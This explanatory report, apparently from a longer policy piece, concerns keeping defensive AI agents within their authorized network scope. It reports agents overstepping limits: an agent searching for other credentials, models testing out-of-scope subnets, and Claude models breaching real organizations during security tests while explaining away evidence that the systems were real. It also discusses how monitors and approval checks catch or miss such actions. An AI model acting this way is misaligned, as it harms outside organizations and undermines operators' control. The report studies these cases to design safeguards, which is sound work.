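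Some cloud labels are more reliable than others. The provider assigns the account number, which is hard to get wrong, but staff enter tags such as "ministry-mail" by hand.

The credentials test for rented clouds avoids most of these problems because the platform checks each command. But if an agent may act wherever its credentials work, a capable one could widen its own scope by finding more. Anthropic's article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that failed to log in partway through a task and began searching files for other access tokens. The rule should therefore limit the agent to its own account and forbid it to use any other credentials.

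Written instructions can set limits that no list of permitted machines or addresses written beforehand could capture. In an example from *ScopeJudge* (2026), a client lets an agent read the help-desk tickets that one analyst can see but forbids it to change who owns a ticket. Tickets are reassigned from a page on the same system, so the forbidden action takes place on a system the agent is allowed to use. The agent, or whatever checks it, has to work out what the client meant.

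### Written limits under pressure

Language models interpret instructions well but don't always follow them over a long task. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human security testers working with such models, describes a session in which the tester authorized two internal subnets (sections of a network). The model found another subnet and tested it without further instruction. In another session, the model suggested an out-of-scope network as a possible next step, the tester selected that option, and the model treated the selection as authorization. It continued even after identifying the network as outside the original scope.

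*ScopeBench* (2026) measured this tendency with 30 scenarios in which the agent could not reach its goal without leaving its written scope. Depending on the model, agents left their scope in an estimated 13 to 66 percent of runs. The scenarios are designed to tempt agents, so the rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work.

Defensive work can create the same incentive, though. If the ministry orders its agent to "stop the attack", the goal lies partly outside the ministry's networks, because the attacker can keep coming back while the command server is running. The agent could carry out an order to keep the attacker out of the mailboxes without leaving the mail service. A ministry that wants its agent to stay inside its own networks should therefore give it a task it can finish there.

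### Anthropic's review of its security tests

The best-documented cases of agents misjudging their scope come from tests of how well they can attack systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, during testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

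Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional setting. The model had internet access, but its instructions stated that it did not, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup. The instructions also set no limits on where the model was allowed to look.

| Model | How it reached a stranger's system | What it did when the system looked real |
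|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Recognized that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | It put harmful software on a public registry, and real systems installed it | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
| An internal research model, one run | It could not reach its target, so it looked for others | Noticed that the machine sat in an unrelated cloud account and stopped |

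Opus 4.7 made the domain-name error listed in the table of methods. It could not find the secret in the fictional company's system, came across a real company with the same name, and took several hundred rows of that company's data. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 noted early that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026 and it took that as a sign that the environment was staged. Fifteen real systems ran the software in about an hour.

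The internal model scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets before breaking into one company's application. It eventually stopped because of the cloud account, which a written scope could have specified from the start. Anthropic thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether.

The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A government can't assume that the owner of a wrongly altered machine will report the mistake, so it would have to check its agent's work itself.

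Only the latest model stopped on its own, which is consistent with newer models behaving better. But Anthropic did not design the runs as a comparison, and it warned against drawing firm conclusions. Each model had a different scenario and different evidence, and two of the models were run only once.

These were also attack exercises, and the models ran without some of the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. Their task was to break into something, whereas a defensive agent starts with machines to protect and usually some record of which ones they are. The rate of six runs in 141,006 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a defensive agent would act outside its scope. The incidents are more useful as examples of how an agent infers its scope when nobody has defined it. Opus 4.7 treated a matching name and a working connection as proof that a system was in scope, and a defensive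 agent with a poor inventory could do the same.

### What made the models stop

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. After a longer analysis in September, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence so that they could continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

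Anthropic's researchers replayed the incidents from chosen points and changed what the model saw. For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the target was real. The model acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unmodified replays, and in about 67 percent after the researchers added a registration record showing a business several years old. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, it acted in 23 percent, and in nearly all of those it only read and changed nothing. A direct prohibition from the operator stopped it completely. When asked whether it had authorization, Opus 4.7 said yes 75 percent of the time, but when asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

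A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it was inserted immediately before the next step, but in only 40 percent when it was inserted three turns earlier. A paragraph about scope at the top of an agent's orders could therefore have much less influence after hours of work. The agent, or a program monitoring it, has to check the scope again at each action.

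The internal model may have stopped by chance. When the researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of cases. But when they gave it a command for abandoning an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it. Limiting an agent to the state's own networks has an advantage over those tests, because an agent that reaches the boundary can always refer the question to an official.

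Separate copies of Mythos 5, with no task to finish, reviewed the evidence piece by piece and judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for about 1 percent of its actions. This difference is a good argument for letting a separate checker that has not been working on the task decide what is in scope.

Newer Claude models did better in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The researchers designed these runs to provoke bad behavior, and the models that misbehaved were right that the environment was simulated, so the figures don't predict how the models would behave in real work.

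The AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble in July. It ran a security challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. It concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

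### Checking each action outside the agent

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a way to keep a defensive agent from making that choice. Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the required format of its report and how much data it may read. A prompt gives instructions for investigating, and a context file describes the network, including trusted subnets and the role of each machine.

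When a sensor raises an alert, an ordinary program called the dispatcher gives the agent a limited view of the logs. The language model investigates and writes a report, but it can't change anything itself. Under the design, the dispatcher acts on the report only if it passes three checks:

1. The report contains the required fields in the required form.
2. The requested action appears in the manifest.
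3. Every target appears in the logs that the agent read.

The prototype enforces the first two. Barbieri and colleagues checked the third only after each run, using the recorded query results, though they think the dispatcher could apply it before acting.

A target can pass all three checks and still belong to someone other than the defender. The third check compares the target with the logs rather than with a list of the defender's machines, so it would catch an invented address but not the bakery's. The context file lists the trusted subnets to guide the language model, but the dispatcher does not use them in its checks. PocketAgents therefore restricts which actions the agent can take, much like SecODD's list of permitted responses, but leaves the model to judge where to take them. Engineers could easily add a fourth check that compared the target's cloud account with the ministry's list,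 but it would repeat any errors in that list.

Barbieri and colleagues tested two such agents in 18 runs of a simulated ransomware attack on a small company.

| Outcome | Runs | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Valid report, and the dispatcher blocked the attacker's connection | 13 | One infected machine, no stolen files |
| Malformed report, which the dispatcher rejected | 4 | Seven infected machines, four stolen files |
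| Valid report that did not confirm an attack | 1 | Seven infected machines, four stolen files |

The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent started work, so an outside check can keep up with an attack far better than an official who takes twenty minutes. But the check was strict enough to reject a run in which the model had written eight report objects along the way but left the report out of its final answer, and the attack went ahead. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o mini, an old model that produced a valid block in two of six runs, while GPT-5.2 did so in all six.

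Every block targeted the attacker's address and port. In one run, the attacker's server shared an address with a harmless monitoring service, and the agent blocked only the port the attacker was using, which is encouraging for the problem of shared addresses. But all 18 runs used the same attack and the same kind of response, and none consisted only of ordinary traffic, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent would block something harmless. The runs also excluded attackers who tamper with logs or plant instructions in them. The manifest would still limit a deceived agent to approved actions, but those could include blocking the ministry's own mail provider.

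Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has an explicit line between inside and outside. In a setting called auto mode, a second model checks each risky action before it runs. Customers can list the domains, cloud storage and internal services that count as inside, and everything else counts as outside. By default, only the code repository the agent is working in counts as inside.

The checking model receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. The September analysis supports this choice: a different Anthropic monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 percent when it couldn't. Even without the explanations, auto mode's checker would have blocked only 7 percent of the internal model's actions, compared with 66 percent of Mythos 5's and 55 percent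 of Opus 4.7's, possibly because the internal model's run looked so much like a normal exercise.

### A password that nobody can safely change

An agent can be right about where a system is and still not know what a command will do. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the main administrator's password on a Windows network. If an attacker steals it, the obvious response is to change it, but services, scheduled tasks and saved management sessions across the network contain copies of the old password and may stop working after the change. There is no reliable way to list those copies beforehand. Engineers also need the administrator account to recover the network if something goes wrong.

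Boboila and colleagues built a defensive system and tested it on two live practice networks, but they conclude that no autonomous system can safely change this password, least of all during an attack. An agent can only restrict the stolen account, recognize that it has reached its limit and report to an operator. If the agent lifts the restriction too early, the attacker can return, but the disruption grows while the restriction stays in place. The agent can't easily tell when the danger has passed, because a stolen password still works after every visible trace of the theft has gone.

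Every method of describing scope would correctly put this account inside the state's own networks, and under the simplest version of the line, the agent could change the account's password without asking. Neither the agent nor an official approving the change can list the saved copies of the password, but the official can phone the people who run payroll and backups, choose a quieter hour and have engineers ready.

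The attacker in the ministry's case is also using an administrator's stolen password. If the nightly backup logs in with that account, changing the password could stop the next backup while the attacker is deleting the old ones. The ministry could put this change on a list of actions that always need approval, but somebody has to think of each entry before the attack.

### How small error rates add up

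In an invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions a day across a government's networks, and 2 percent of them concern outside systems. The agent mislabels 5 percent of those outside actions as inside and 1 percent of the inside actions as outside. If *N* is the number of actions, *q* the share that are outside, *m* the share of outside actions mislabeled as inside and *f* the share of inside actions mislabeled as outside, then:

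unapproved outside actions = *N* × *q* × *m* = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10

approvals = *N* × *q* × (1 − *m*) + *N* × (1 − *q*) × *f* = 190 + 98 = 288

The agent would act on outside systems ten times a day without approval. It would also send officials a request every five minutes around the clock, and about a third of these would be unnecessary. Many of the ten daily mistakes might be harmless, such as reading a public page. But they would not be spread evenly, and a single outdated address could direct all ten at the same bakery.

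One remedy is to treat every unknown system as outside. Suppose this cuts the share of outside actions the agent mislabels as inside from 5 percent to 1 percent but, because the inventory is incomplete, makes the agent ask about 10 percent of its inside actions.

| Per day | Agent guesses when unsure | Unknown systems count as outside |
|---|---|---|
| Outside actions without approval | 10 | 2 |
| Outside actions sent for approval | 190 | 198 |
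| Inside actions sent for approval | 98 | 980 |
| Total approvals | 288 | 1,178 |
| Average time between requests | 5 minutes | 73 seconds |

The cautious rule prevents eight unapproved actions a day but requires 890 extra approvals, or about 111 for each mistake it avoids. That could be worthwhile if one mistake might cause a diplomatic dispute. But during an attack, many of the 980 needless requests would delay work on the government's own machines.

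Anthropic measured a similar trade-off when it built auto mode. A quick, cautious filter wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage reduced the false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent. Those miss rates come from only 52 real cases, and they cover dangerous actions in general, not actions outside a network specifically. If the same rates applied to the invented government, each day the quick filter would produce 833 false alarms and miss 13 outside actions, while both stages together would produce 39 false alarms and miss 34.

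More approvals also make each one less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the tool's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

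Anthropic sells the automatic alternative, and the testers were not protecting their own systems. An official responsible for a ministry's network would probably be more careful. Still, to keep each official to at most 50 requests a day, the government would need 6 officials for the 288 approvals and 24 for the 1,178. With fewer officials, the cautious rule could let more harmful actions through, because tired officials would approve them along with everything else.

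The agent could make fewer needless requests by asking about machines instead of actions. The 980 needless requests might concern only 40 unregistered machines. Once an official confirmed that a machine belonged to the state and added it to the inventory, the agent could stop asking about it. The official would have to specify exactly which machine the confirmation covered and for how long, because a model in *Beyond Automation* took one selected option as lasting permission.

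An attacker could also exploit the cautious rule. Using an administrator's stolen password, the attacker might delete entries from the inventory, so that the agent had to ask permission before defending the ministry's own machines. The attacker could also add an outsider's machine, which would allow the agent to attack it. Ordinary administrator accounts should therefore be unable to change the inventory, and the agent should treat a sudden change to it during an incident as a warning sign.

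In the ministry's case, the agent could classify most systems within seconds, because the mailboxes and the backup are in the ministry's cloud account and the 400 routers and the command server are not on any of the ministry's lists. An unregistered system would be harder to classify, such as a mail server that a contractor set up last month. If the attacker reached that server, the agent would have to wait twenty minutes before defending it, even though it belongs to the ministry.
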